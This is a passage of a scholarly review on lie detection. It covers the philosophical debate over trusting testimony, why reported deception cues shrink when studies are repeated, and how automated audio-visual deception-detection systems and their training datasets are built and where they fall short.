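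Bogaard and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people who could see the speaker and those who had only sound or a transcript. They had expected those who could see the speaker to do worse, because visible behaviour might distract them. The result agrees with the earlier meta-analysis, in which only silent video differed from the other formats. Verschuere and colleagues improved accuracy by telling people exactly what to judge, which seems to help more than general knowledge about cues.

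### Can listeners justify their trust?

These results matter to philosophers because much of what people know comes from others. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to believe a stranger who says that the station is closed just because she said so. Reductionists think that a listener needs some independent reason to trust the speaker. Anti-reductionists think that being told can be enough, unless there is a reason for doubt.

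Elizabeth Fricker's influential version of reductionism, first set out in 1994, depends on listeners monitoring speakers for signs of insincerity. She argues that a responsible listener must do this because lies are common enough to make uncritical trust gullible. She also thinks that ordinary listeners can do it, because insincerity "is very frequently betrayed in the speaker's manner". In her theory, monitoring protects people from lies and, when a speaker seems sincere, gives them a reason to believe her that doesn't depend on taking her word for anything.

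Kourken Michaelian in 2010 and Joseph Shieber in 2012 used research on lie detection to argue that listeners lack the ability to tell honest speakers from dishonest ones, and Graham agrees. If the signs of lying are too weak to distinguish the two, seeming sincere is very little reason to believe someone, and watching for those signs offers little protection.

Fricker replied that people who fail to detect lies in a laboratory may not fail in ordinary life, just as the errors of a brain fed false experiences would not show that normal eyesight is unreliable. Experiments often don't include liars who act in bad faith, for their own gain, and fear being caught. Graham answers that some studies do include such liars, among them criminal suspects and people who cheated in Levine's experiments, and that people judge them no more accurately.

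He also cites a survey in which 202 students recalled how they had discovered a lie. Only 2% mentioned the liar's behaviour alone, while 32% had heard the truth from someone else and 18% had found physical evidence. The survey could not include lies the students never discovered, and the researchers warned against taking the percentages too literally. Still, few students seem to have caught a liar the way Fricker describes.

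Fricker's other reply is more promising. Listeners can also consider whether a claim is plausible, whether the speaker has a motive to lie and whether she has been reliable before. A shop assistant, for example, has little reason to lie about which shoe sizes are in stock. Graham accepts that these are good reasons but doubts that they can rescue the theory. They often rest on what other people have said, and a listener may have none of them when a stranger speaks, whereas Fricker needed a reason that was always available.

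In later work, Fricker accepts that whether people can monitor speakers reliably is a question for experiments. She still thinks justified trust requires reliable monitoring, and says that if people can't do it, they may sometimes be too credulous. Graham concludes instead that philosophers should drop the requirement. He thinks lying is rarer than Fricker assumes. Surveys find that people tell an average of one or two lies a day, many of them trivial, and that a small minority of people tell a large share of them.

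Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 statements a listener hears are lies, and that she judges statements as accurately as the people in the 2006 meta-analysis. She would reject about 24 of the lies and about 370 of the true statements. Of the statements she accepted, 4.4% would be lies, compared with 5% if she had believed everything.

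## Why reported cues shrink or disappear when studies are repeated

Cues to lying are weak on average, but single studies regularly report strong ones. In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, Levine (2018) cites a 1985 experiment by deTurck and Miller, whose method he considers unusually realistic and rigorous. Six behaviours, including hand gestures, pauses and the delay before answering, distinguished liars from truth tellers, with effect sizes from 0.72 to 1.18. In the 2003 meta-analysis, the average effect sizes for hand movements, pauses and delay were all between 0.00 and 0.02.

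Average effects in meta-analyses have also shrunk. The table gives effect sizes, ignoring their sign, for the five cues in Levine's comparison that were significant in a 1981 meta-analysis. The last column comes from two meta-analyses by Sporer and Schwandt.

| Cue | 1981 | 2003 | 2006–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal pitch | 2.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pupil dilation | 1.49 | 0.39 | – |
| Shrugs | 0.48 | 0.04 | – |
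| Touching oneself or objects | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Speech errors | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Some shrinkage was likely because the 1981 review covered only two to 16 studies of each cue, and when a cue stands out after so few studies, the result is usually partly due to chance. But the estimate for pitch fell to less than a tenth of its original value.

### Small samples

In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke found that the studies behind the 2003 averages had a mean sample of about 41 people. The median cue has an effect size (d) of 0.10, and a study with that many people has a 6% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. This probability is called statistical power. Under the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of studies would produce a significant result even if the cue had no real effect, so a study this size is hardly more likely to detect the median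 cue than to find one that doesn't exist.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers do detect. With 41 people, the standard error of d (roughly how far estimates tend to fall from the true value) is about

2 / √41 = 0.31

and an estimate has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. A team studying a cue with a true d of 0.10 can therefore get a significant result only by overestimating it at least sixfold. Nearly one in five of the significant results would even point the wrong way, with liars showing less of a behaviour that they really show slightly more. A study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this cue.

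### Selective reporting and flexible coding

Researchers and journals are more likely to report significant results than null ones. This publication bias can make an unrelated behaviour look like a cue to lying. Suppose 1,000 teams each test 41 people on a behaviour that has nothing to do with lying. About 25 teams will find that liars show significantly more of it, with an average d of about 0.76. If all 25 publish their results and only one in ten of the other teams do, a reviewer who averages the published studies will get a d of about 0.14, which is larger than that of the median cue in the 2003 meta-analysis.

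Published studies can also omit the numbers needed to calculate an effect size, which Luke found was the case for 41% of the effects. DePaulo and colleagues counted the non-significant ones as zero, but a reviewer who drops them instead will tend to get larger averages. This may help explain why DePaulo and colleagues found an average d of 0.00 for hand movements in their 2003 meta-analysis (29 studies, 951 people), while Sporer and Schwandt found 0.38 in theirs (five studies, 308 people). Levine notes that Sporer and Schwandt were stricter about which studies they included.

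Coders usually record many behaviours, and each comparison is another chance to find a difference by luck. If ten behaviours are unrelated to lying and to each other, the probability that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers also decide whether to count self-touching and playing with objects together, whether to measure movements per minute or per word, and whether to analyse the whole interview or only the crucial answer. Each choice may be reasonable, but a researcher who tries two versions of all ten measures has up to a 64% chance of a false positive, or less if the two versions give similar results.

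Outsiders can seldom check how much coders' choices mattered. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) examines 30 publications on "complications", details that make a story less straightforward, such as forgetting one's swimming costume. Truth tellers supposedly mention more of them. The publications defined the cue fairly consistently, but their coding protocols and anonymised raw data were not publicly available. If another team repeats such a study and finds nothing, the original researchers can say the new coders misapplied the definition, and nobody else can check. Complications are a verbal cue, but coders have at least as much discretion when deciding whether a hand movement is a gesture or a fidget.

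### Simulated literatures

Luke used Monte Carlo simulations to investigate how much low power, small numbers of estimates and publication bias could distort a whole field. In this kind of simulation, the researcher sets the true differences between liars and truth tellers, and a computer draws random numbers to represent people's behaviour. The computer can then simulate many small studies, discard some of the non-significant results and average the rest for each cue, as a meta-analyst would. The researcher can compare these averages with the true differences, which are unknown in real studies.

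Luke simulated 30 literatures and concluded that many published estimates may be greatly inflated, and that the published record is compatible with no real cues to deception existing.

The published record could also be a mix of real but weak cues and false positives, so this argument does not prove that no cues exist. Luke argues that the record contains too little information to tell "whether any given effect is real or a false positive". The argument also depends on how many null results went unpublished, which nobody knows. Large studies with methods fixed in advance could settle the matter, but more small studies of the same kind would not.

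### Different cues in every study

Luke and Levine both point out that the most studied cues tend to have the smallest estimated effects. Levine calls this a decline effect and finds it strange, since real effects normally become easier to detect as data accumulate.

Chance alone can produce part of this pattern. If a cue is unrelated to lying and each study has 41 people, the average effect across three studies will typically be about 0.14 above or below zero, compared with only about 0.05 across 30 studies. Rarely studied cues will therefore look stronger even if researchers publish everything. Chance is a harder explanation to support for the drop in pitch's effect between 1981 and 2003, because that effect started at 2.26. Whatever the cause, a large effect based on a few small studies is a poor guide to what later studies will find.

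Levine is mainly puzzled that nearly every study finds some cue to lying. In 136 of the 144 samples Hartwig and Bond collected, the cues taken together had a multiple correlation of at least 0.20 with lying, but the strongest cue differed from study to study. Levine argues that researchers pick out the cues that distinguished liars in their own recordings, publish them as support for their favoured theory, and seldom test them on anyone else's recordings. The support disappears when a meta-analyst averages the same cue across studies.

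In an experiment published in 2005, Levine and colleagues taught one group of people to look for four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and another group to look for four that it had not. The group taught the supposedly valid cues judged the recordings less accurately than people with no training. When the researchers coded the recordings, they found that three of those four cues were significantly related to lying, but in the opposite direction from that reported in earlier research.

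The recordings showed only two speakers, each telling four truths and four lies. The significant differences in behaviour between truths and lies had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.35. The two speakers differed from each other by 0.41 to 2.72 on seven of the eight cues, and each speaker's behaviour also varied from one truth to the next and from one lie to the next. Two speakers are far too few to establish how liars behave, but many people have trained or tested lie catchers on recordings of only a few speakers.

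Levine concludes that cues are real but idiosyncratic, specific to one person's message in one situation. The evidence doesn't require so strong a conclusion. In a study of average size, chance alone typically produces a multiple correlation of about 0.4, so luck could explain much of the success in the 136 samples. Recording the same people again in similar circumstances would help to separate the two explanations, because only a personal habit should reappear.

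Levine recommends cross-validation, which works in either case. Researchers fit an equation to one set of recordings, then test it, unchanged, on another before publishing it. He expects the practice to be unpopular because far fewer findings would pass the test.

### The televised appeals

The best-known finding to undergo such a test came from *Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012), the study of relatives' televised appeals discussed above for its findings on microexpressions and grief. Matsumoto and Wilson's objection that most experiments involve trivial lies does not apply to it. The study covered 78 people from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States who had appealed for the return of a missing relative or for information about a relative's murder. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the death, on evidence such as DNA or the victim's blood, or because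 they had led police to the body. For most of the 43 genuine pleaders, courts had convicted somebody else on similar evidence.

Coders who did not know who was lying classified the emotion in each of the 74,731 video frames, separately for the upper and lower face. They also recorded blinking, gaze and gestures, and software counted types of words. Ten Brinke and Porter expected the clearest cues in the direct appeal, when the speaker asks the public, the missing person or a kidnapper for help. Only 52 people made a direct appeal, and half of them were lying. Four measures differed significantly between the liars and the truth-tellers.

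| Cue in the direct appeal | 26 genuine pleaders | 26 deceptive pleaders |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise in the upper face | 5 people | 15 people |
| Happiness in the lower face, such as a smirk | 6 people | 13 people |
| Average length | 48 words | 22 words |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 5% of words | 14% of words |

Each cue had a plausible explanation. The apparent surprise was probably a failed attempt at sadness, and the smirk might have been leaked satisfaction or nervous laughter. Short appeals suggested mental effort or caution about giving details, and words like "maybe" suggested reluctance to commit to the lie. Ten Brinke and Porter combined the four cues in one equation, which correctly classified 24 of the 26 genuine pleaders and 23 of the 26 liars, or 90.4% overall.

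Of the 28 measures listed for the direct appeals, 11 were too rare to analyse. Ten Brinke and Porter tested the other 17, kept the four that had worked and used software to choose the best weight for each. The resulting equation classified 90.4% of the 52 people correctly, but these were the same people used to build it. The university publicised the research in UBC Okanagan News' *Emotional pleas focus of extensive psychology study* (2011), which said that ten Brinke "can tell who is lying and who is not". Ten Brinke and Porter themselves called for tests on different and larger samples.

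Chance is unlikely to explain all four differences. If 17 independent measures had nothing to do with lying, four or more would be significant only about 1% of the time, though these measures were not all independent. Based on the averages above, both groups used about two or three tentative words per appeal, so the higher percentage among liars may largely reflect their shorter appeals.

The two groups also differed in who they were appealing for. Of the 26 liars, 14 were appealing for a spouse or partner, compared with none of the genuine pleaders, most of whom were parents appealing for a child. Someone who ignored behaviour, and simply called every spouse or partner a liar and everyone else truthful, would have classified 40 of the 52 people (77%) correctly. If partners speak more briefly than parents in such appeals, the equation could have been separating partners from parents rather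 than liars from truth-tellers.

Ten Brinke and Porter also describe a day-long workshop that taught these findings to psychologists and raised their accuracy from 46.4% to 80.9%. But the test videos were of the same pleaders the findings came from, so the result doesn't show whether the training would help with other cases.

Thirteen years later, ten Brinke, Sprigings and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with new cases in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception*, a registered report. Because ten Brinke led both studies, the outcome is hard to blame on hostile or inexperienced researchers.

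*Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (UBC Okanagan News, 2025) reports that some of the cues appeared again and others did not, and that overall they predicted who was lying no better than chance. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, lists the outcome of repeating *Cry me a river* as "mixed". That is fair for the separate cues, but the 90% accuracy was not reproduced.

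Fitting a rule to accidents of one sample, so that it fails on new cases, is called overfitting. It can ruin a rule even when some of its parts are sound. In an invented example, four unrelated cues each have a d of 0.80 in the first set of cases, and the rule gives them equal weight. Their combined d is 1.60, and the rule is right 79% of the time. In the new cases, two of the cues recur at half their former strength, one disappears, and one reverses, so that honest people now show it more. The combined d is then

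(0.40 + 0.40 + 0 − 0.40) / √4 = 0.20

and accuracy falls to 54%. With about 50 cases, nobody could distinguish that from guessing, which would produce scores anywhere between about 36% and 64%. A result at chance level therefore leaves room for a little real information. It leaves no room for anything like 90%, because even with only 30 new cases a method that accurate would almost never score so low.

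Ten Brinke now warns against assuming that signals found in one group apply to everyone, especially in police interviews. She suggests that lie detection may need a more personalised approach. Overfitting also affects software, which can learn from thousands of measurements instead of four.

### What a failed repeat can mean

When researchers repeat a study and find no significant effect, the original result may have been due to chance. Or the effect may be real but smaller than first reported, or exist only in the original setting. Comparing one significant result with one non-significant result doesn't show which of these is true.

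A repeat study can look like a failure even when its result is compatible with the original. Suppose a study of 41 people finds a d of 0.80 for some cue, and a repeat with 100 people finds 0.25. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.44 for the first study and from about −0.14 to 0.64 for the second, so a true d of 0.40 would fit both. The data don't establish that the two results differ, since a gap of 0.55 could easily arise by chance between studies of these sizes.

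A repeat study gives better evidence against an effect when it closely copies the original and its analysis can support the absence of an effect, rather than merely fail to find one. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, asked ferry passengers to lie or tell the truth about their travel plans. In the original study, truth tellers had mentioned more specific times than liars had. The repeat used nearly the same setting, procedure and coding but found no such difference. Its statistical power was 0.77, slightly lower than the researchers wanted, but a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect.

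Claims that an effect depends on the setting need evidence of their own. Levine complains that theorists use such claims to protect their theories. When an expected cue doesn't appear, they conclude that the stakes were too low or the conversation too short, and their only evidence is the missing cue. To show that the setting matters, researchers would have to code behavior in both settings by the same rules, find a difference, and then find it again with new people.

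### Emergency calls

Research on emergency calls shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. In 2009, Harpster and colleagues reported that they could distinguish innocent people who called 911 in the United States to report a killing from callers who were involved in it. Most of the cues were in what callers said, but a few were in their voices. Guilty callers gave irrelevant information and contradicted themselves, while innocent callers sounded urgent and varied their tone more. Irrelevant information alone had a correlation of 0.81 with guilt and identified it 91% of the time.

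Markey and colleagues (2022), in *Deception Cues During High-Risk Situations*, observe that this would be among the largest effects ever found in the social sciences. The lead author seems to have coded the calls alone. He had also contacted the detectives on each case to get the calls, so he may have known who was guilty, which could have influenced how he classified ambiguous remarks.

Two later teams, whose coders did not know who was guilty, tested many of the same cues. Only two of their 22 comparisons agreed with the original. Markey and colleagues caution that these studies were small, with a power of between 0.48 and 0.62 to detect a moderate correlation of 0.30. But if every cue had a correlation of 0.30, about 11 to 14 of the 22 comparisons should have detected it. Low power is therefore a poor explanation for the failures unless the true correlations are much smaller than 0.30,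 and so even further below 0.81.

The two successes were also weak. O'Donnell, Shelton and colleagues point out in *My child is missing* (2022) that both came from a study of 50 calls, of which only five contained irrelevant information and only four contained conflicting facts. In the other study, of 175 calls, deceptive callers were more likely to have a varied tone of voice, the reverse of the original finding.

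Markey and colleagues then did roughly what Levine recommends. Three judges who did not know the case outcomes listened to 82 calls, half from people later found guilty, and sorted 86 descriptions by how well they fitted the caller. Thirty-nine descriptions were significantly related to guilt, compared with about four expected by chance. Deceptive callers seemed more reckless, theatrical, moody and evasive, and honest ones more candid, focused and cooperative. The researchers used the whole pattern as a template and scored 64 new calls by how closely they matched it. Deceptive callers scored higher, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan.

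This is better evidence than the original study, and it suggests that calls from killers and from innocent people differ. It doesn't show that the template would work elsewhere. The same judges coded both sets of calls, and both sets came from public sources such as news outlets and police releases, which may over-represent unusual cases. Many of the descriptions are also impressions of the story. One of the strongest signs of honesty was a "plausible and believable" message, which a listener can't pick up from tone of voice.

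The findings on emotion also conflict. Markey and colleagues found that deceptive callers sounded more emotional and nervous, whereas Harpster and colleagues had associated an emotional voice with honesty. An analysis of 50 transcripts described by O'Donnell and colleagues found that truthful callers used more words expressing anxiety and other negative feelings. These studies measured different things, so they may not contradict each other directly, but a dispatcher would not know whether to treat emotion as a sign of honesty or deception.

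O'Donnell and colleagues, several of whom worked for the FBI, tested the indicators on another kind of call, in which caregivers reported a missing child. Some of the caregivers had falsely reported an abduction. Those false reports lacked the traditional signs of deception, and many of the indicators from earlier research appeared in none of the calls. The researchers conclude that the indicators may depend on the type of crime or may be unreliable altogether.

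Both explanations are plausible. A parent whose child has disappeared can't describe the child's injuries, and a dispatcher will ask that parent different questions than they would ask someone standing beside a body. But the original findings had already failed to recur in calls about killings, so they weren't well established even for that type of crime. Some of the definitions were also vague. "Acceptance of death", for example, might mean saying that the victim is dead or just using the past tense.

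Police training began before these questions were settled. Harpster and a colleague turned the findings into a checklist with 15 indicators of innocence and 38 of guilt. Bean, Wulff and colleagues (2026), in *From Caller to Suspect*, describe a course called "Is the Caller the Killer?", which treats opening a call with "hello" as one sign of guilt. They report that the study behind the course has repeatedly failed to replicate.

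Bean and colleagues ran four studies on why innocent callers come under suspicion, in which members of the public or police officers listened to real or simulated emergency calls. Callers who seemed more emotional and urgent aroused less suspicion, while those who seemed to be managing what they said or how they came across aroused more. Police officers also found male callers more suspicious than female callers reading the same script. If Markey and colleagues are right about emotion, listeners are drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

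Bean and colleagues cite the case of Thomas Perez, whose manner on the phone made a dispatcher feel that "something was off". Perez falsely confessed to murdering his father, who turned up alive days later. Such cases show that an impression formed during a call can have serious consequences, though they can't be used to estimate how often calls mislead the police.

### Telling a story backwards

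If natural cues are weak, interviewers might be able to strengthen them. In one technique, they ask people to describe events in reverse order. The theory is that lying already takes mental effort, so the extra demand should affect liars more than truth tellers and widen the difference between them. In 2012, Vrij, Leal, Mann and Fisher reported two experiments that supported this.

*Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?* (Brimbal, Jones and Quinby, 2025) is a registered replication of both experiments. In the first experiment, participants completed a mission and then had two interviews about it, lying in one and telling the truth in the other. In each interview, they told the story in chronological order and in reverse. The researchers coded the cues from the original study and others that the theory predicts.

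Truth tellers gave more detailed and plausible accounts. The difference in detail fits earlier research. Levine, in *Cues and Cue Theories*, considers detail probably the best documented cue, though he puts its effect size at only about a fifth to a third of a standard deviation. But telling the story backwards did not widen the gap between liars and truth tellers on any of the cues, old or new, so the effect that was supposed to make these differences more useful did not recur.

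The second experiment tested whether the technique helped people judge the accounts. Participants read two transcripts or watched two videos from the first experiment, then rated how truthful the speakers were and decided whether each was lying. Reverse order affected only their yes-or-no verdicts on people telling the truth, and it did not improve accuracy overall. One significant result among several comparisons could easily be chance. Brimbal and colleagues recommend developing the theory further before training investigators in the technique.

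## How software turns a recording into a verdict

Software can measure many more behaviours than a human coder can, and it applies the same rule to every recording. That removes the inconsistency of human judges, but it can't make weak cues stronger. The software has to learn its rule from recordings that people have already labelled as lies or truths, so its verdicts depend heavily on how they chose the labels.

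*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition in which 18 teams built software to recognise lies in unfamiliar recordings. The organisers published a baseline, a working system for the teams to improve on. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design it follows in more detail.

### One clip, step by step

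Suppose the clip shows a witness answering a question in court for 28 seconds. One program finds her face in the picture, then crops and straightens it. The system keeps 64 of these face images, evenly spaced, or one every 0.44 seconds. A microexpression lasting a fifth of a second would fall entirely between two images more than half the time.

This step often fails on real footage. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) used only 81 of the 121 clips in a courtroom collection, because in the others the face tracking failed or the camera showed something other than the speaker. Guo and colleagues kept 108 of the same 121, so two systems described as tested on the courtroom data may have been tested on different sets of clips.

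The next step turns the images into features, the measurements the software uses. A program called OpenFace estimates 35 values for action units and eight for the direction of gaze. Another program estimates how closely the face matches each of five emotional categories, how pleasant the expression is and how aroused the person seems. Together they produce 50 estimates for each image. The emotional estimates depend on the disputed assumption that a face shows what somebody feels.

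The face images also go directly into a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. This network had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs. It converts each face into a list of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can identify one as a measure of smiling. The list may also reflect the speaker's age or make-up, or the lighting in the room.

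The system turns the voice recording into a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A second network processes this picture much as it would a photograph. The picture captures pitch, loudness and pauses, but also the echo of the room and the quality of the microphone. The baseline doesn't use a transcript.

The baseline also does not measure posture or hand movements. Other systems do, by tracking points on the body such as the shoulders and wrists. Some also measure head pose, the angles at which the head turns, nods and tilts.

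The system must now reduce the measurements from 64 images to a single result. The simplest way is to average them, but this discards their order. If the lip corners are raised in 16 of the 64 images, the average is 0.25 whether the witness smiled before the difficult question or after it. Guo and colleagues instead trained a small network to reduce the measurements from each image to one number, and then reduce the 64 numbers to two, one for truth and one for deception. For the face images, they also tried a network that processes the images in order and retains some information from earlier ones.

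Fusion combines information from the face, the measured behaviour and the voice. In score fusion, each source produces its own score and the system averages them. Scores of 0.7 from the face images, 0.6 from the measured behaviour and 0.3 from the voice would give 0.53. In feature fusion, the system combines the features first and produces one score from all of them. It can then learn, for example, that a smile matters only when the voice is strained, but this flexibility also makes overfitting easier. The baseline uses feature fusion, with six layers of calculations that mix numbers within each source and then across sources.

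The final score lies between 0 and 1, and the competition treats it as the probability that the speaker is lying. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a lie. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which describes the previous year's competition, includes a sample entry with a score of 0.14431. That clip counts as truthful, as would one with a score of 0.49, because the rules have no category for "uncertain". A higher threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more lies, like the stricter rule for hand movements in the first section. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that this witness is lying only if somebody has checked that about 70% of people like her, in the same situation, are lying when they score 0.7.

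### Chosen features, raw video and language models

Older systems use only features that researchers chose in advance. In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues used the average of each action unit over a clip, the average and spread of the speaker's pitch, and the lengths of pauses and stretches of speech. They also had people code gestures. When two coders independently labelled 56 clips, they agreed on the hand movements in 95% but on the direction of gaze in only 55%.

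Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, explain why researchers still choose which features to measure. A network for recognising emotional expressions can learn from about 500,000 labelled images, but the collections of lies they used had at most a few hundred recordings each. They therefore used networks trained for other tasks to measure gaze, head pose and expression, and calculated statistics such as the average of each measurement. They ranked these statistics by usefulness and gave the best ones to a simpler classifier. People can inspect such a system and compare it with research on cues, but it will miss any behaviour the researchers didn't choose to measure.

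Other systems learn directly from the video. *GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 128 frames from a recording and passes them, in short segments, through a large video network whose weights stay fixed. This network turns each segment into 768 numbers. The system averages these across segments, and a smaller network learns to adapt the result to lie detection. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing frames with strong action units, very short expressions or varied gaze, but evenly spaced frames worked better overall. The competition baseline uses both named measurements and the face images themselves.

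Some systems from 2026 add a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The team that won the 2026 competition first converted facial measurements into sentences, describing an action unit well above its usual level, for instance, as "clearly active". A language model then wrote an analysis of each description and produced ratings for cognitive load, conflicting emotion and suppression. These became one of four inputs to the final network. The team reasoned that the meaning of a raised lip corner is already known, so a network with little data shouldn't have to rediscover it. But a raised lip corner doesn't establish that the speaker was suppressing something. The language model has to infer that from its general training, which probably included popular advice on spotting liars as well as research.

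In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have a language model process the picture and sound and write a report with sections for video cues, audio cues, reasoning and prediction. They argue that an investigator needs to know why a system labels somebody deceptive. To create reports for training, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to describe what was visible and another model to describe the voice. GPT-4o then wrote an argument that led from these descriptions to a judgement. People corrected invented cues and faulty logic, and GPT-4o reworded the results to create more examples. *DeceptionX* (2026) and *ThinkDeception* (2026) also train a model on written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers. The annotations for *DeceptionX* came mainly from a language model, with human help.

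A report of this kind is easier to check than a bare score, but readers can check only part of it. Huang and colleagues had people examine 100 of the finished reports for cues that were wrong or didn't exist. A reader can replay the clip to confirm that the witness raised her eyebrows, but not that she raised them because she was lying, or that the prediction depended on her eyebrows rather than something else in the recording. The training reports don't provide evidence of this either, because GPT-4o, which helped to write them, had no independent knowledge of which behaviours accompany lies. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade the system's reports by comparing them with the training reports, so a high grade shows that the system reproduces their style of argument.

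### What the software learns from

These six collections differ in what they treat as a lie.

| Collection | Recordings (lies) | Speakers | Setting | What makes a recording a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 (61) | 56 | Trials and related footage | Usually, a court found the defendant guilty |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 (162) | 35 | Laboratory | The speaker chose to misdescribe a photograph |
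| MU3D | 320 (160) | 80 | Laboratory | The speaker claimed to like a disliked person, or the reverse |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 (862) | 26 | American talk show | The speaker misdescribed a hidden object, or the truth was unclear |
| DOLOS | 1,675 (899) | 213 | British comedy game show | The show revealed that the speaker's story was false |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 (1,130) | 1,695 | Game shows in four countries | The show revealed that the speaker was posing as someone else |

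The 2026 competition used the first four for training and part of DOLOS for its first test. Even the largest dataset is small for this kind of learning. If a system records 50 measurements from each of 64 images, each clip yields 3,200 numbers, not counting the face images or the sound, but Real-life Trial has only 121 clips.

Laboratory recordings have the clearest labels, but the people in them have the least at stake when they lie. Participants in Bag-of-Lies described six to ten photographs and decided each time whether to be honest, with no reward for lying. In the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D), each person told two truths and two lies about people they knew.

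### Courtroom labels

Real-life Trial attracts researchers because its speakers had a great deal to lose. Şen and colleagues, who include creators of the collection, describe how its clips were labelled. If a court found a defendant guilty, the defendant's denials and any testimony in the defendant's favour count as lies, and truthful clips come from witnesses in the same trial. Truthful clips also include some suspects' answers about facts that the police had verified, and statements by people whose convictions were later overturned.

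Relying on verdicts can mislabel clips. The people in those last clips had earlier been convicted, and at the time this method would have labelled their honest denials as lies. Other wrongly convicted defendants may still be in the collection with the wrong label.

A verdict also concerns a charge, not every sentence the defendant speaks. *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) quotes part of a clip labelled deceptive, from a closely related collection. The defendant describes having a drink or two at a bar, says she is a trained dancer and recalls dancing alone. All of that could be true even if she committed the crime. Similarly, a mother who gives her guilty son an alibi may have confused two evenings rather than lied.

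Jurors may also have convicted a man partly because he looked shifty, which creates the same circularity as in the example of the detective and the squirming suspect.

Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know the truth of every clip. They therefore combined each person's clips and tested only whether the software could match the trial's outcome, which they assumed was correct. This fits the labels better, but it changes the question from whether a statement is a lie to whether a court convicted the speaker.

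Some trials allow better labels. *Lexical vs. Surface Features in Deceptive Language* describes DeCour, a collection of transcripts from Italian trials for false testimony and calumny (falsely accusing someone of a crime). Because the lie was itself the offence, the judgments set out what the defendant had said and what had really happened, so researchers could label individual statements as true, false or uncertain. However, DeCour contains only text, so it cannot be used to study faces or voices.

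### Lies on game shows

The DOLOS collection comes from a game show with many speakers, in which one player reads a statement about their own life from a card and the opposing team asks questions and guesses whether it is true. One player falsely claimed to have passed toilet paper under a cubicle wall to Madonna. Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues (2023), who describe the collection in *Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, argue that such shows combine motivated speakers, statements known to be true or false, and plenty of footage.

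The show reveals whether the statement was true, and every answer then gets the same label. The player with the Madonna story also said he had gone to a particular nightclub. He may have gone there, but the clip would still count as a lie. Clips in DOLOS last from 2 to 19 seconds, so some clips labelled as lies may contain nothing false.

The scoring also gives honest players a reason to act shiftily. The opposing team wins the round if it guesses correctly, so a player with a true story wins only if the others disbelieve it. Few honest travellers at a border would try to seem dishonest, so a system trained on these players could learn the wrong cues for honesty as well as for lying.

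The T4-Deception dataset uses clips from four countries' versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three people claim to be the same person and two of them are impostors. The labels are reliable, but an impostor who pretends to be a surgeon also knows less about surgery. Hesitation in a clip may therefore show ignorance of the subject, which a liar concealing his own actions wouldn't have. Most of the 1,695 clips come from the United States and Germany (1,578), with only 66 from Vietnam and 51 from Bulgaria.

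Box of Lies has more basic faults. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) points out that its creators labelled passages deceptive when it was unclear whether they were true, which helps explain why 82% have that label. The DOLOS paper reports that 537 of the 1,049 clips don't show the speaker's face, and that the host appears far more often than anyone else.

Lies on these shows may well require quick invention, and software could learn something about that. But they reveal little about guilt or fear of punishment, because everyone has agreed to the deception and losing carries no criminal penalty. Many of the speakers are also professional performers.

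Dinges and colleagues tried to record lies that people chose to tell for their own benefit. About 100 people each rolled a die and reported the result, earning one euro per point reported, or nothing for a six. A webcam recorded the roll and the claim, and participants knew that the experimenter would not see the recording. The footage allows each claim to be labelled true or false with certainty. The payment gave participants a real temptation to lie, though nobody could gain more than five euros by doing so.

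### Whatever separates the labels

During training, the software compares its score for each clip with the label. If y is 1 for a lie and 0 for a truth, and p is the score, the error is

error = −[y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a clip labelled as a lie, a score of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. The training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the total error and repeats this many times. Because the error depends only on the score and the label, the program can learn any difference between the clips labelled as lies and those labelled as truths that reduces the error, whether it comes from lying, the camera or the kind of people in each group.

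Real-life Trial contains an obvious difference of this kind. Camara and colleagues kept 110 of its clips and found that 35.3% of the women's clips were truthful, compared with 78.6% of the men's. Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful, regardless of behaviour, would match the label in 77 of the 110 clips, or 70%. Software can exploit this difference without being given the speaker's sex, because faces and voices reveal it. It could learn to classify higher voices as lying, and a researcher might mistake that for confirmation of the small link between pitch and lying.

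Other differences are harder to recognise. Dinges and colleagues found that speakers in the deceptive courtroom clips turned their heads further to the side, and suggest that guilty people may avoid eye contact. But a defendant under questioning may be facing a lawyer who stands to one side, while an exonerated man giving an interview may be facing the camera.

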